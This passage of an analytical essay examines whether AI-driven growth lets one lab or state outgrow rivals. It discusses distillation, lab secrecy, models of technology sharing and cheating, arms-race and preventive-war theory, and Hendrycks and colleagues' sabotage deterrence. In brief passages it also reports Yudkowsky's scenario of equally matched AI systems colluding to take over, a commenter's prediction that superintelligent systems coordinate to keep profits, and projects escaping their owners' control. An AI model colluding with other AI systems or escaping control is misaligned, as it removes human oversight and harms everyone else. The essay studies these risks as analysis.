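The last column shows how much more training compute the laggard would need to match the leader's score without better algorithms, based on Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how scores rise with compute. By the same estimate, closing the eight-point gap between open and closed models in 2026 would have taken about 3.4 times as much compute.

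### What public scores leave out

A public ranking shows when companies release their models, which may be long after they start using them. According to The Indian Express, between July and October 2026 Anthropic finished training three models that it had still not released when METR published its findings. Its researchers could use these models, while rivals and the public could see only older ones. Rivals may also hold models back, so nobody outside the companies knows whether the real gaps between them are wider or narrower than the public ones.

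Benchmark scores are also a poor measure of how much research a company can do. A company with ten times as many chips as a rival with an equally good model could run ten times as many AI researchers at once, or test ten times as many ideas. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its main internal platform. By one estimate, 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into experiments rather than the final training of models. A company can therefore gain a large advantage in research long before any of it appears in benchmark scores.

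### How methods pass between companies

Followers have kept up partly because they can learn from the leaders. In a technique known as distillation, for example, a developer sends an existing model thousands or millions of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, but it requires access to the existing model. If a company keeps its best model to itself, rivals can't distill it until the company releases it or someone steals it.

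Publishing a result can help rivals even when the publication leaves out the method. Davidson points to OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1, which included a graph showing that the model did better the longer it worked on a problem. Other developers could see from the graph that the approach worked and was worth copying. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model within months, and Davidson says it both copied and improved on American training techniques.

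Companies now have more reason to keep such results secret. Anthropic told METR that it made redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining exactly what drove the acceleration risked "handing out a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that secrecy made METR's work harder to check. If automation makes research methods more valuable, it could therefore slow their spread.

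Researchers who change jobs take their experience with them, including knowledge of what failed, which companies seldom publish. Meta set up a new AI laboratory in 2025 largely by hiring from its competitors. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, according to Rai, so automation has not yet reduced the number of people there who could take such knowledge elsewhere.

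### When people no longer carry the knowledge

Hiring would matter much less if AI systems did the research and people no longer understood the details. The LessWrong reader who argued that a small nation could outgrow the world also expected leaks and espionage to fall sharply. No human spy could join a research team made up entirely of AI systems, and the reader thought a company could prevent leaks by its own AI more easily than leaks by thousands of employees.

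He added that people copy at human speed. If AI made one country's research 100 times faster, that country would make 50 years of progress at today's pace in the six months a rival's engineers might need to take apart and copy one of its products.

Davidson replied that the rival would have AI too. He argued that copiers start with more clues than inventors, so AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing. He also thought that spying and hacking accounted for only a small part of diffusion, and that most of it came from sales and publication. The disagreement was ultimately about how good the rival's AI would be. Davidson estimated that if AI software improved extremely fast, a six-month lag could equal a millionfold difference in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. He accepted that the rival might then copy too slowly to catch up,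 at least until the leader ran out of software improvements.

Automation could also make theft more rewarding. An employee who leaves takes only part of a company's knowledge, but a thief can copy a trained AI researcher in full by copying its weights, the numbers that make it up. A rival with enough chips to run the stolen weights would acquire the whole research team at once. Its gain would last only until the leader trained something better, so it would have to keep stealing to stay level.

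## When does trading technology keep rivals level?

Rivals may trade know-how willingly as well as lose it to theft. In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky named two ways this trade could keep them level. They might all trade every advance, or each might get most of the research it uses from outside, so that a gain of its own would not lead to many further gains. He mentioned both in passing and didn't say how much trade would be enough.

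### How much sharing is enough?

A simple model gives a rough answer, though it is only an illustration and its values are invented. Call the capabilities of two rivals *a* and *b*, and let a share *θ* of the research that each one uses come from the other. Rival A grows at the rate

*k*(*a*^(1 − *θ*) × *b*^*θ*)^*φ*,

and B grows at the same rate with *a* and *b* swapped. Here *k* sets the overall pace and *φ* is the strength of the feedback. If *φ* is 0, both grow at a constant percentage rate. If *φ* is 1 and *θ* is 0, each rival's growth rate doubles whenever its capability does, as in Davidson's formula for self-reinforcing growth.

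While the rivals are nearly level, at a capability of about *x*, the gap between them grows at the rate

*kφx*^*φ*(1 − 2*θ*).

The gap here is the logarithm of *a*/*b*, which for small leads is almost the same as the percentage lead. If each rival gets a quarter of its research from the other, the gap grows half as fast as it would without sharing. If each gets half, the gap stops growing because both draw equally on the same research, and if each gets more than half, the gap shrinks.

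Getting half from outside is enough only when there are two rivals. If 25 countries all drew equally on everyone's work, each would contribute 4% of the total and get 96% from outside. A smaller outside share would leave each country some advantage from its own discoveries. The table shows how a 5% lead changes by the time everyone is ten times as capable, with *φ* at 1.

| Research from outside | Lead between two rivals | Lead in a race of 25 |
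|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 60% | about 60% |
| 20% | 21% | 35% |
| 50% | 5% | 16% |
| 90% | 1% | 6% |

Yudkowsky's remark about outside research holds in this model. A country that gets 90% of its research from others will grow only 4% faster if it makes its own part 50% better. If it got 20% from others, the same improvement would make it grow 38% faster.

The formula is less reliable when one competitor is well ahead. With *θ* at one half, a leader twice as capable as its rival would grow 29% more slowly than it would alone, because the formula makes it rely on weaker research. A real leader would stop using research it didn't need, so its outside share would fall as it pulled ahead, and the gap would grow faster.

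Sharing know-how also doesn't equalise rivals' numbers of computers or factories. One LessWrong commenter suggested that an AI could give away all its innovations and still outgrow its smaller competitors, if one large AI discovers more than several small ones of the same total size.

### Copying at a fixed speed

Suppose the laggard also copies things the leader doesn't share, and that copying alone would close the gap at a rate *λ*. The gap then shrinks only while *λ* is larger than *kφx*^*φ*(1 − 2*θ*). Take *k* = 0.5, *φ* = 1, *θ* = 0.2 and *λ* = 0.4, with time in years. At *x* = 1, feedback widens the gap at a rate of 0.3 and copying closes it at 0.4, so the laggard slowly catches up. Once *x* passes about 1.33, feedback outpaces copying and the gap widens.

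The rivals reach that point after six months, when a 10% lead has shrunk only to 9.7%. After a year they are twice as capable as at the start, and the lead is back to slightly more than 10%. Less than ten months later they are ten times as capable and the lead is 20%. The lead widens because the laggard copies at a fixed speed while growth keeps accelerating.

The result changes if copying speeds up along with everything else. If *λ* were 0.4*x*, it would always exceed 0.3*x*, the rate at which feedback widens the gap, and the race would remain stable. Davidson and his critic on LessWrong disagreed about whether AI would speed up copying as much as inventing.

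### Blocs instead of countries

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson starts from the idea that bigger economies grow faster once growth is self-reinforcing. He adds that countries that trade extensively grow more like one economy, so the size of the trading bloc is what matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it didn't trade while all other countries traded with each other, it would be competing with an economy about three times its size.

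Under Davidson's growth formula, if the large bloc started by growing at 3% a year, the United States would start at 1%. The US share of world output would then fall from 25% to 10% in 25 years and to below 5% in 30.

To leave the rest of the world behind, a country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output at the start. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 72%, and the same relative growth would give China about 67%. Britain's rise is a weak precedent because it took four centuries and still left the country far short of half.

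An alliance of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia might already qualify, since by Davidson's figures they together produce about 50.5% of world output. However, such a thin majority would take a very long time to matter. Under the formula, the alliance's economy would have to grow about 50-fold before it was more than twice the size of the rest of the world's. Copying or limits to growth would probably change the outcome long before then.

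### What a break in trade would cost

No country makes everything it needs, so a country that left the world economy would lose a lot of output. A government has less to fear from this when the economy grows faster, because output recovers sooner. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. Its output would have to double about 1.6 times to recover, which would take 48 years if output doubled every 30 years, 19 months if it doubled every year and 11 days if it doubled every week.

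His example assumes that every country loses the same proportion of its output. Suppose instead that the leader produces 55 of the world's 100 units and falls to a third of that, while the others fall only to half of their 45. The leader then produces about 18 units and the others 22.5, so it loses its majority. A country that depends on a foreign monopoly for its chips could easily be in that position.

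Davidson doubts that trade would stop suddenly. He expects a leader with most of the world's output to threaten to stop trading, and to use that threat to negotiate a deal that spares both sides the loss but still lets it outgrow the others. Or it could withdraw gradually, so that its output keeps growing, though more slowly for a while. A country with a quarter of world output has no such threat, because its share would shrink if trade stopped.

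### American AI in German factories

Davidson considers the spread of technology the strongest objection to his argument. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technology that already existed. A leader that wanted to stop rivals from catching up this way would have to forbid sales that make it richer. Suppose it produces 60 of the world's 100 units of output, and a sale adds 1 unit to its own output and 3 to everyone else's. The leader is better off, but its share of world output falls from 60% to 58.7%.

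Private companies have no reason to care about that share. When an American firm sells a new machine to a German one, other German firms learn from it too, and nobody pays the United States for what they learn. A government could in principle allow only sales whose price covers this learning, but Davidson thinks that would take very impressive coordination.

He also expects much of the new industry to develop outside the leading country. If American companies had the best AI, they would have plenty of intellectual labour, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials would still be elsewhere. The most profitable arrangement would be for American AI to direct German workers, who would use German machines to build robots. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too. If the US government banned the service, American AI companies would lose much of their revenue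 and might lose the customers to Chinese competitors.

Some actors might still be willing to accept that loss. Davidson mentions a small group that seizes power in the United States and uses obedient AI to run the government and economy. A single company with a monopoly on advanced AI would also find it easier than a country to refuse harmful sales. He thinks the most likely case is an alliance of the United States and its partners that extends today's chip export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian states.

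The LessWrong critic was not reassured by factories on German soil. He pointed out that European colonisers had also built mines, railways and plantations in other people's countries, and this did not make the inhabitants their equals. Davidson found the comparison chilling but replied that the German government could tax whatever the factories produced. The tax would give Germany income, but not necessarily the knowledge to design the next robot, and only that knowledge would raise *θ* in the model above.

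In another reply, a commenter disputed the assumption that American AI companies would compete to offer Germany good terms, predicting that superintelligent systems would find ways to coordinate and keep most of the profit.

The leader also gets know-how from other firms. Davidson observed that an AI company would work much faster with ASML's help than without it, and that ASML could wait six months and deal with a rival instead. His critic thought the AI company could hire away ASML's staff, buy the firm or pay its suppliers to switch customers. Davidson expected even that to delay the company by many months, because ASML had built its plants from many years of its suppliers' output. If he is right, outside firms with rare skills would keep the leader from outgrowing everyone and might help a laggard catch up. They would lose this influence once AI could rediscover what they know.

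### Selling last year's model

A leader can trade a great deal without selling its best technology. The LessWrong critic expected an AI company with a large lead to sell its second-best systems and keep the best ones for its own use. Customers would buy the second-best systems because the alternatives would be much worse.

Delayed sales help steady a race by limiting how far behind in time customers can fall. If the leader sells everything three months after developing it, nobody who can afford it needs to be more than three months behind. But with that delay, the leader's private technology is 1.2 times as good as what it sells if capability doubles every year, and 8 times as good if it doubles every month.

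The leader also decides how long the delay lasts. It could sell promptly while it needs the revenue to buy chips, then hold back for a year once it no longer does. Companies already use new models internally before releasing them, as Anthropic did with three models in 2026. Sharing that is prompt enough today could therefore become far too slow without any change in policy.

### The advance that nobody mentions

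Yudkowsky's main doubt about sharing was whether partners would be honest. In his scenario, the first team to make working uploads could publish its methods and give everyone else a chance to join in. But it would have to trust that no partner was hiding a trick that made uploads run ten times faster. At ten thousand times human speed, an upload gets about 27 years of working time in a day, and the trick would raise that to 274 years.

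A partner can be honest about nearly every advance and still hold back half of its progress. About 47 successive improvements of 5% compound to a tenfold gain, so a country could publish 47 such improvements and keep a single tenfold advance to itself. Anyone who only counted advances would find that it had shared 98% of them.

More partners also mean more chances for one to cheat. If each of a country's 24 partners has a 5% chance of hiding something important, the chance that at least one does is about 71%.

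Even a little cheating gives a rival an advantage if nobody notices. Suppose two rivals each make ten different discoveries a year, and each discovery adds 5% to capability. If they share everything, both get 20 a year. If one secretly withholds two a year, it still gets 20 but the other gets only 18. The cheater is 10% ahead after one year and 63% ahead after five.

A firm that takes all the technology others share and shares none of its own gets 63% ahead in a single year. In 2008, a reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that Google was already moving in this direction, because it took freely from outside and did not share everything it built. But Google later published the transformer, the design most leading AI models now use, and its competitors benefited greatly.

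### Could partners catch a cheat?

Partners can count a rival's factories, power stations and chips more easily than its ideas, because a new robot plant shows up in satellite photographs and a faster way to run uploads needs no new building. The rival might reveal a hidden method by selling a product that the shared methods could not have produced, but it can avoid that by using the method only for research.

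Inspectors could visit the laboratory, but they would have to come often, because uploads running at ten thousand times human speed would each do 192 years of work in a week. Human inspectors could not read the results in time, so each side would need AI that it trusted to inspect the other side's work.

Inspection is also easiest when rivals need it least, because those who share everything have nothing to hide from an inspector. Rivals who share only half their technology will try to keep inspectors away from the rest, just as Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's published assessment. An inspector whom both sides trust could check for hidden advances without passing on the methods behind them, but the rivals would have to agree on the inspector and grant access to everything.

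### Who would leave first?

If partners catch a cheat, they can stop sharing with it. In the two-rival example, each rival becomes 2.65 times as capable every year while they share, but only 1.63 times if they work alone. The threat of slower growth is a strong reason to stay honest, and probably the nearest thing in this model to the "centripetal forces" that Yudkowsky thought a self-swallowing world would need.

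Rivals have less reason to share technology as each does more of its own research. If each side's automated laboratories make ten discoveries a year and eight are the same, sharing raises each side's total only to 12. Each side then becomes 1.8 times as capable over the year, compared with 1.63 times without sharing. A rival that hopes to win the race might well give up that small advantage to keep its work secret.

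Groups may also have a motive to leave. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc for fear of being shut out of a later one, and that could keep the original 100 together.

Davidson doesn't think the risk of a later split would always deter a bloc's members. They might accept the risk, share an ideology that makes a split unlikely, or use AI to make a binding promise. If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half of it from leaving. Davidson finds shared ideology and government power the most convincing reasons, but government power wouldn't help an alliance, since no member can compel the rest to stay.

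One LessWrong reader doubted that even countries would stay united. If a few people owned most of the AI, they would no longer depend on the rest of the population, and the government might be too weak to stop them from breaking away. A smaller group would also find it easier to keep its technology secret.

### Can AI systems use each other's discoveries?

Sharing technology helps a laggard only if it can use what it receives. A country without the right machines gains little from instructions for making an advanced chip. Yudkowsky thought AI systems of different designs would have even more trouble using what they shared with each other, and he and Hanson disagreed about this at length in 2008.

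Yudkowsky found it hard to imagine AI systems exchanging what they had learned, because the designs he had seen at AI conferences had so little in common. Even two copies of the same program would have trouble. If each formed its own concept of an apple and built further ideas on it, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". He expected the problem to get worse as AI became more sophisticated, and perhaps to ease only at a very advanced stage. Improvements to an AI's code would also tend not to spread, because an AI can change its own code more easily than it can adapt the change for a system with different code.

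Hanson thought the variety was typical of a young technology. Inventors try many designs at first, then most adopt whatever works best, and common standards make it easier to exchange parts. He expected AI to follow the same pattern.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post that compares their predictions with later events, judges Hanson clearly right about this. ("FOOM" is slang for a sudden, local leap in an AI's abilities.) Most AI developers now use the transformer, so a better transformer helps with speech, text and images. Developers also reuse what one model has learned about pictures or language in other systems, and can merge two image generators that started as the same model by averaging their weights.

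Several commenters disagreed with *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. One replied that averaging works only if the models share a starting point and early training, which rules out most pairs of large language models. Others pointed out that developers mostly train new models from scratch and throw away what the old ones learned. Nobody has a simple way to move a fact from one model to another except to train the second model on it.

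The two sides are partly talking about different things, methods and the skills of trained models. Developers can exchange methods easily, because a paper or code about transformers is useful to anyone who builds them. Moving a skill from one trained model to another is much harder. AI developers can stay level in a race by sharing methods alone, as long as they keep using similar designs and are willing to publish.

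Recent experiments suggest that transfer between models is more feasible than Yudkowsky expected. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used a simple mathematical mapping to translate between the internal states of small and large language models. This let them transfer sparse autoencoders, which are tools that break a model's internal state into separate features. Starting from a small model's autoencoder reduced the training needed for a large model's autoencoder by up to 50%, though some kinds of features transferred better than others. The experiment showed that the models represent text in similar ways, but it mainly transferred a tool for studying models and did not give the large model new knowledge.

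*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer to transferring a skill. It extracted step-by-step reasoning from Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and induced it in models from another family. This worked about as well as transfer within a family. But it also worked about as well as asking the receiving models to reason step by step, so those models probably had the skill already, whereas a laggard needs abilities that its own model lacks.

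Other pairs of models have proved less compatible. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model could pass its internal state directly to one trained by a different organisation, and some pairs missed the success criteria the researchers had set in advance. The paper notes that AI systems still communicate almost entirely in ordinary text, which any model can read but which carries only part of what a model has learned.

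Even where direct exchange works, a rival may be afraid to accept what it is offered. A commenter on Hanson's blog warned in 2008 that an adversary could hide malicious tricks in the material it shared, and that the recipient might struggle to find them. Two hostile states would probably exchange research papers more readily than parts of their AI systems.

### Level with each other but not with people

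AI systems might also be able to cooperate in ways that human rivals can't. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AI systems to companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce their contracts and deal with what the other side conceals. Merging avoids some of these problems, but then the owners have to supervise a larger organisation. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AI systems than to companies, since two AIs could create a third to replace them both.

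A merger would end the race between two rivals and the problem of hidden advances. But each would first have to know what the other wanted, and an AI's goals may be encoded in a neural network in a form nobody can read. An AI that can copy itself to another computer may also be harder to punish for breaking a deal than a person or a company.

Yudkowsky did not think that successful trade between AI systems would protect people. He expected human brains to benefit from very few of the improvements the systems exchanged, because applying them would take extremely advanced technology for uploading and altering minds.

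In his view, AI projects that advanced in step could therefore still agree among themselves to take over. He assumed that their developers had failed to make them safe, which equal progress would not fix. A race that is stable, in the sense that the gaps between competitors stay small, could still end very badly for everyone else.

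## Could rivals of equal strength be driven to build up or strike first?

Rivals that trade enough to stay equally strong may still fear each other. Gubrud was considering this situation because he expected several countries to acquire molecular manufacturing at about the same time.

### A generation late

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud imagined basic machines that could copy themselves in as little as 15 minutes. They would multiply until they ran short of matter or energy, then make more specialised machines to produce the weapons. He thought the whole build-up might take only a day. At 15 minutes per doubling, one kilogram of machines would become a billion tonnes after 40 doublings, or ten hours.

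A country that starts one generation late has half as many machines as its rival. If the machines double every 15 minutes, a delay of an hour leaves it outnumbered 16 to one, and a delay of three hours 4,096 to one. Gubrud thought an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. A government that suspected its rival of rearming therefore could not safely wait for proof.

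However, this disadvantage would be temporary if both countries own equal amounts of matter and energy, because the one that starts an hour late catches up once both have used up their supplies. A late start is therefore dangerous only if the rival uses that hour to attack or to seize resources that nobody owns, such as those of the oceans and space. Gubrud expected countries to try to seize these resources unless they had already agreed how to divide them.

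He also doubted anyone would hold back for long. Weapons would be so cheap that a country with a modest arsenal would be leaving nearly all its capacity unused. It might expand cautiously at first, but others would notice and respond. A country that knew its technology was slightly inferior might start in secret to gain an early lead, then feel it had to use that lead before losing it.

### When opposing forces mingle

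Gubrud thought two equal arsenals could still be dangerous once the build-up was complete, especially where opposing forces share the same space. Small armed devices from both sides would fill the oceans and the orbits near Earth. An attacker could send its devices a coded order moments in advance and have them all strike at once. The other side could program its devices to hit back automatically, but because no warning can travel faster than light, it might not reach them before they were hit.

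The closer together the devices are, the less a warning helps. If weapons travel at one kilometre a second, a strike between opposing devices 100 metres apart takes a tenth of a second, and a warning could travel up to 30,000 km in that time. If the build-up has brought the devices to within a metre, a strike takes at most a thousandth of a second and the warning gets no farther than 300 km.

Sensors in such numbers would also find missile submarines, whose ability to hide helped keep the Cold War stable. Along land borders, where each side's forces stay on their own territory, a strike would be very fast but would not keep getting faster as arsenals grew.

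### What each claim assumes

Gubrud's claim about arms races and his claim about crises rest on different assumptions.

| | Arms-race claim | Crisis claim |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | Starting to build late | Being struck first |
| Speed required | Factories that copy themselves in minutes or hours | Weapons that hit before the victim can respond |
| What must already exist | Finished weapon designs, materials and any special facilities | Large opposing forces close to each other |
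| What would weaken it | Slow factories, or early warning of a build-up | Forces kept apart, or a nuclear arsenal that survives the attack |

The arms-race claim is much weaker if factories take about a year to copy themselves, as Davidson and Binder estimate, because a week's delay then reduces a country's relative strength by only about 1%. Gubrud acknowledged that even early molecular factories would take longer than 15 minutes to copy themselves. The crisis claim depends less on this speed, because ordinary factories could fill a disputed sea with armed drones over several years, and those drones would be just as vulnerable to a surprise attack.

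Gubrud's historical evidence came from the 13 years between the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Tension peaked as both sides introduced long-range missiles, which cut warning times to minutes. Arsenals kept growing for decades afterwards, but by then most people accepted that nobody could win a nuclear war. This suggests introducing a new weapon is more dangerous than having a large stock of familiar ones, though this is only one case.

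### Why rational rivals might fight

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is nearly always a peaceful settlement that both should prefer, as Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war*. Political scientists have therefore tried to explain why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one.

One explanation is that governments hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence, and its army had improved more than most foreigners realised. But, as Fearon points out, Russia had no reason to believe mere claims of strength, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making victory less likely. Russia refused to make real concessions to a country it thought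 would never dare attack. Automated production could make such mistakes more common, because a country's strength would depend on what its factories could make next month, and the country could not show a rival its designs without helping the rival copy them.

The other explanation is that a state may be unable to trust its rival to keep a deal. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argued that large, rapid shifts in power can cause this problem in several kinds of conflict, including preventive wars and surprise attacks. A state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival generously in future, but once it is strong enough, it will gain by breaking the promise. Powell concluded that the rival foresees this and uses its power while it still has it. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, adds that both states would prefer a reliable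 guarantee to war, but both know that no guarantee would be reliable.

### How large a shift leads to war?

A simple version of this theory shows how much the balance of power has to change before a declining state would strike first. Two states share benefits worth 1 a year. Each values next year's benefits at *δ* times this year's. The declining state would win a war with probability *p* now and *q* next year. War permanently destroys a share *d* of the benefits, and the winner takes what is left.

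If the declining state attacks now, it can expect *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *δ*). If it waits, the rising state can give it at most everything this year, which is worth 1. From next year on, the rising state will offer only what its rival could gain by fighting at the new odds, *q*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *δ*), and the declining state values that at *δ* times as much today. It therefore attacks if

(*p* − *δq*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − *δ*.

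Suppose *δ* is 0.9, so that all present and future benefits together are worth 10. War destroys a fifth of them, and each state has an even chance of winning today, so attacking now is worth 4 to the declining state. The two can agree on a deal if the declining state's chance of winning next year is at least about 42%. At 45%, waiting is worth up to 4.24. At 30%, it is worth at most 3.16, and no promise that the rising state would keep can prevent a war.

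Faster production makes it more likely that one state's chance of winning a war will fall. Suppose each state's chance equals its share of their combined weapons. If the two start with equal arsenals and one arsenal then grows faster, the other state's chance of winning falls below half.

| Rising state's relative strength doubles every | Declining state's chance of winning next year | Most it can gain by waiting | Result (attack is worth 4) |
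|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 48% | 4.48 | Deal possible |
| 3 years | 44% | 4.19 | Deal possible |
| year | 33% | 3.40 | War |
| 3 months | 6% | 1.42 | War |

A deal remains possible as long as the rising state's strength relative to its rival grows by less than 40% a year, which means it doubles no faster than about once every two years. Fast production alone does not shift the balance between equal rivals who start building at the same time. But if both can double their arsenals every year and only one has started, they are in the third row of the table.

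More frequent negotiations would hardly help. If the states met every month, the rising state could hand over only a month's benefits before the balance shifted again. The most it could gain without causing a war would be about 2.7% a month, or 37% over a year.

The same reasoning connects Gubrud's two claims. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain, drawing on Powell, a large advantage from striking first is equivalent to a large, rapid shift in power. Suppose whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time. If a state holds back and is then attacked, its chance of winning falls from 70% to 30%, even though neither side has built new weapons.

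Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid shifts in power caused by economic growth exceedingly rare. That counts against using the theory to explain many past wars, but it is less reassuring about the future, because in the past no country could double its industry every year. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's explanations to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. It argues that hidden strength and, above all, promises that nobody can trust create a significant risk of war before one state achieves superintelligence.

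### Do nuclear weapons still deter?

The calculation above assumed a war that destroys a fifth of everything, but a nuclear war would destroy far more. If each side has an even chance of winning now and war destroys at least 80% of the benefits, the declining state never attacks, even if it expects to have no chance of winning next year. One more year of benefits is worth at least as much to it as a 50% chance of controlling what survives the war.

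But this protection also weakens when the balance shifts faster. If the declining state will lose all its power within a month instead of a year, the rising state can offer it only one month's benefits. Peace would then hold only if a war would destroy at least about 98% of everything.

This extreme case probably exaggerates the danger, because a state with working nuclear missiles, however few factories it has, could still threaten to destroy its rival's cities and demand better terms than the formula allows. Its bargaining power would depend mainly on whether its missiles would survive the rival's build-up.

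Gubrud thought nuclear weapons might not deter rivals from striking first. Self-copying machines could dig deep shelters for an entire population within days and build as many missile interceptors as their owners wanted. Insect-sized devices could enter a rival's territory and quietly disable its warheads. A government that discovered them would have to decide whether they were there for ordinary spying or were the start of a war.

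Gubrud also described how nuclear states could respond by building more warheads. A country such as China or India could build tens of thousands in about a decade with ordinary technology, and molecular manufacturing could raise the number to millions. Nuclear weapons might therefore still deter attack, but this would require another arms race. He doubted that even this balance would be stable, because an unplanned fight in orbit or at sea could grow into a general war.

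A lead in production also takes time to become a lead in weapons, because engineers must still design and test the weapons before factories can build them. Suppose a country with the world's best factories needs three years to develop a working missile defence. Its rivals may observe the tests and use those years to add warheads or decoys. A country that already has a finished design can skip this stage, so secret designs might worry rivals more than visible factories.

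Shulman and Armstrong similarly thought a one-generation lead in technology was much less likely to be decisive than a lead of many generations, which could let a state safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals. A country that is slightly behind in military drones, for example, can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. Automated production alone gives a country more of the weapons it already knows how to make. Automated research is therefore probably a greater danger to the nuclear balance, because it could produce several new generations of technology before a rival responds.

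### The danger of expecting a war

In the formula, *q* is what leaders believe about the future, and they may be wrong. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 45%, but its leaders expect it to fall to 30%. They will start a war that an accurate forecast would have prevented.

Hanson warned in *Total Tech Wars* that the belief that a rival will accept only total victory can be self-fulfilling. A side that believes this stops sharing technology and puts all its resources into the struggle, which gives the rival good reason to do the same. The war need not begin with shooting, since the best strategy may be to grow quietly and convert the gains into military power only at the end.

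Hanson thought people were especially likely to make this mistake about technology. Governments have wasted money on many projects because they believed their country had to win some race, and they tend to overestimate both the benefit of being first and the harm of letting others dominate. He also pointed out that a big technological change makes the outcome of any rivalry less certain, which gives hope to the weaker side and may give the stronger side more reason to see a threat.

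In a comment under Hanson's post, Yudkowsky replied that the technology itself partly determines whether a winner can take everything. He described three possibilities:

- Progress is smooth enough that nobody can dominate, even if rivals share nothing.
- Progress is somewhat steep, so one rival will dominate unless they share their advances.
- Progress comes in sudden leaps or is hard to share, so one rival may be able to take over however much they have shared.

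He thought a self-fulfilling prophecy was possible only in the middle case, where the outcome depends on whether rivals cooperate. He placed nanotechnology there and AI among the sudden leaps, so by his account Hanson's warning applies fully to nanotechnology, the technology that worried Gubrud. Hanson replied that he had not yet seen a strong enough argument for treating AI as so different.

### Deterrence by sabotage

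In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that a race for AI could tempt states to attack, but argue that the threat of attack could make the race more stable. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to give its owner unchallenged power or escape its owner's control. If every government knows this, none has much to gain from starting such a project. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

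Sabotage could escalate. A state would begin by spying on the project, then might secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the building or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments can already do most of this and would probably not need bombs.

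Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that a state could protect its project. No existing defence stops hypersonic missiles from hitting a data centre above ground. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. They want states to agree not to try, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their missile defences in 1972.

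In the earlier formula, sabotage limits the fall in *q*. Suppose a state expects its chance of winning a war to fall from 50% to 30%, but sabotage could keep it at 45%. Waiting would then be worth up to 4.24 instead of 3.16, while an attack would still be worth 4. The state would prefer sabotage to war as long as it lost less than 0.24, or about three months' benefits, from the sabotage and any retaliation.

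### Would the threat work?

Analysts at the American research organisation RAND were among those who questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the proposal appeared. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Sabotage has to come before the feared event, so it is closer to the preventive war it is supposed to replace.

A standoff based on threats of sabotage also requires governments to agree on what would justify an attack, and AI research has no obvious threshold. Anthropic's AI took over much more of the company's research during 2026 without any single event that a rival could have treated as a warning. A state that acts too early would be attacking an ordinary company, but if it waits for certainty, it may be too late. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to describe in advance what they would do at each stage, and to use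 the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI inspectors might be able to check a data centre and report only whether it was following the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues present the standoff as a way to gain time for such measures, and don't expect it to last for decades.

Easy sabotage may also tempt states that would never start a war. A government that can secretly spoil a rival's training run might do it just to help its own companies. The rival might also mistake an ordinary technical failure for an attack, since training runs often go wrong.

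Automated production would make the threat of sabotage less effective. Destroying half of a rival's factories sets it back by one doubling, and destroying 99.9% sets it back by ten. Ten doublings would take about ten years if factories take a year to copy themselves, but only two and a half hours if they take 15 minutes. Sabotage is a much greater threat today because no country can quickly replace a damaged chip plant or the machines inside it. Hendrycks and colleagues list chip plants among the possible targets. Deterrence by sabotage therefore works best while closure is low, and could fail just as rivals became able to make everything for themselves.

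### Agreements and talks

Gubrud hoped that states would limit their build-ups by treaty. He thought huge quantities of weapons, and the factories needed to make them, would be hard to hide from inspectors each country had agreed to admit. He wanted a worldwide ban on weapons in orbit, and rules for dividing the resources of space and the oceans before anyone could exploit them. He expected such agreements to be much easier to reach in peacetime than after an arms race had begun.

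Shulman and Armstrong were less hopeful about AI, which needs no rare materials and leaves fewer traces than a nuclear programme. Other states can also punish a country that secretly builds a nuclear bomb, but a country that secretly made very fast AI progress might become strong enough to ignore them. But they thought states would gain more from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, because an AI accident could harm everyone.

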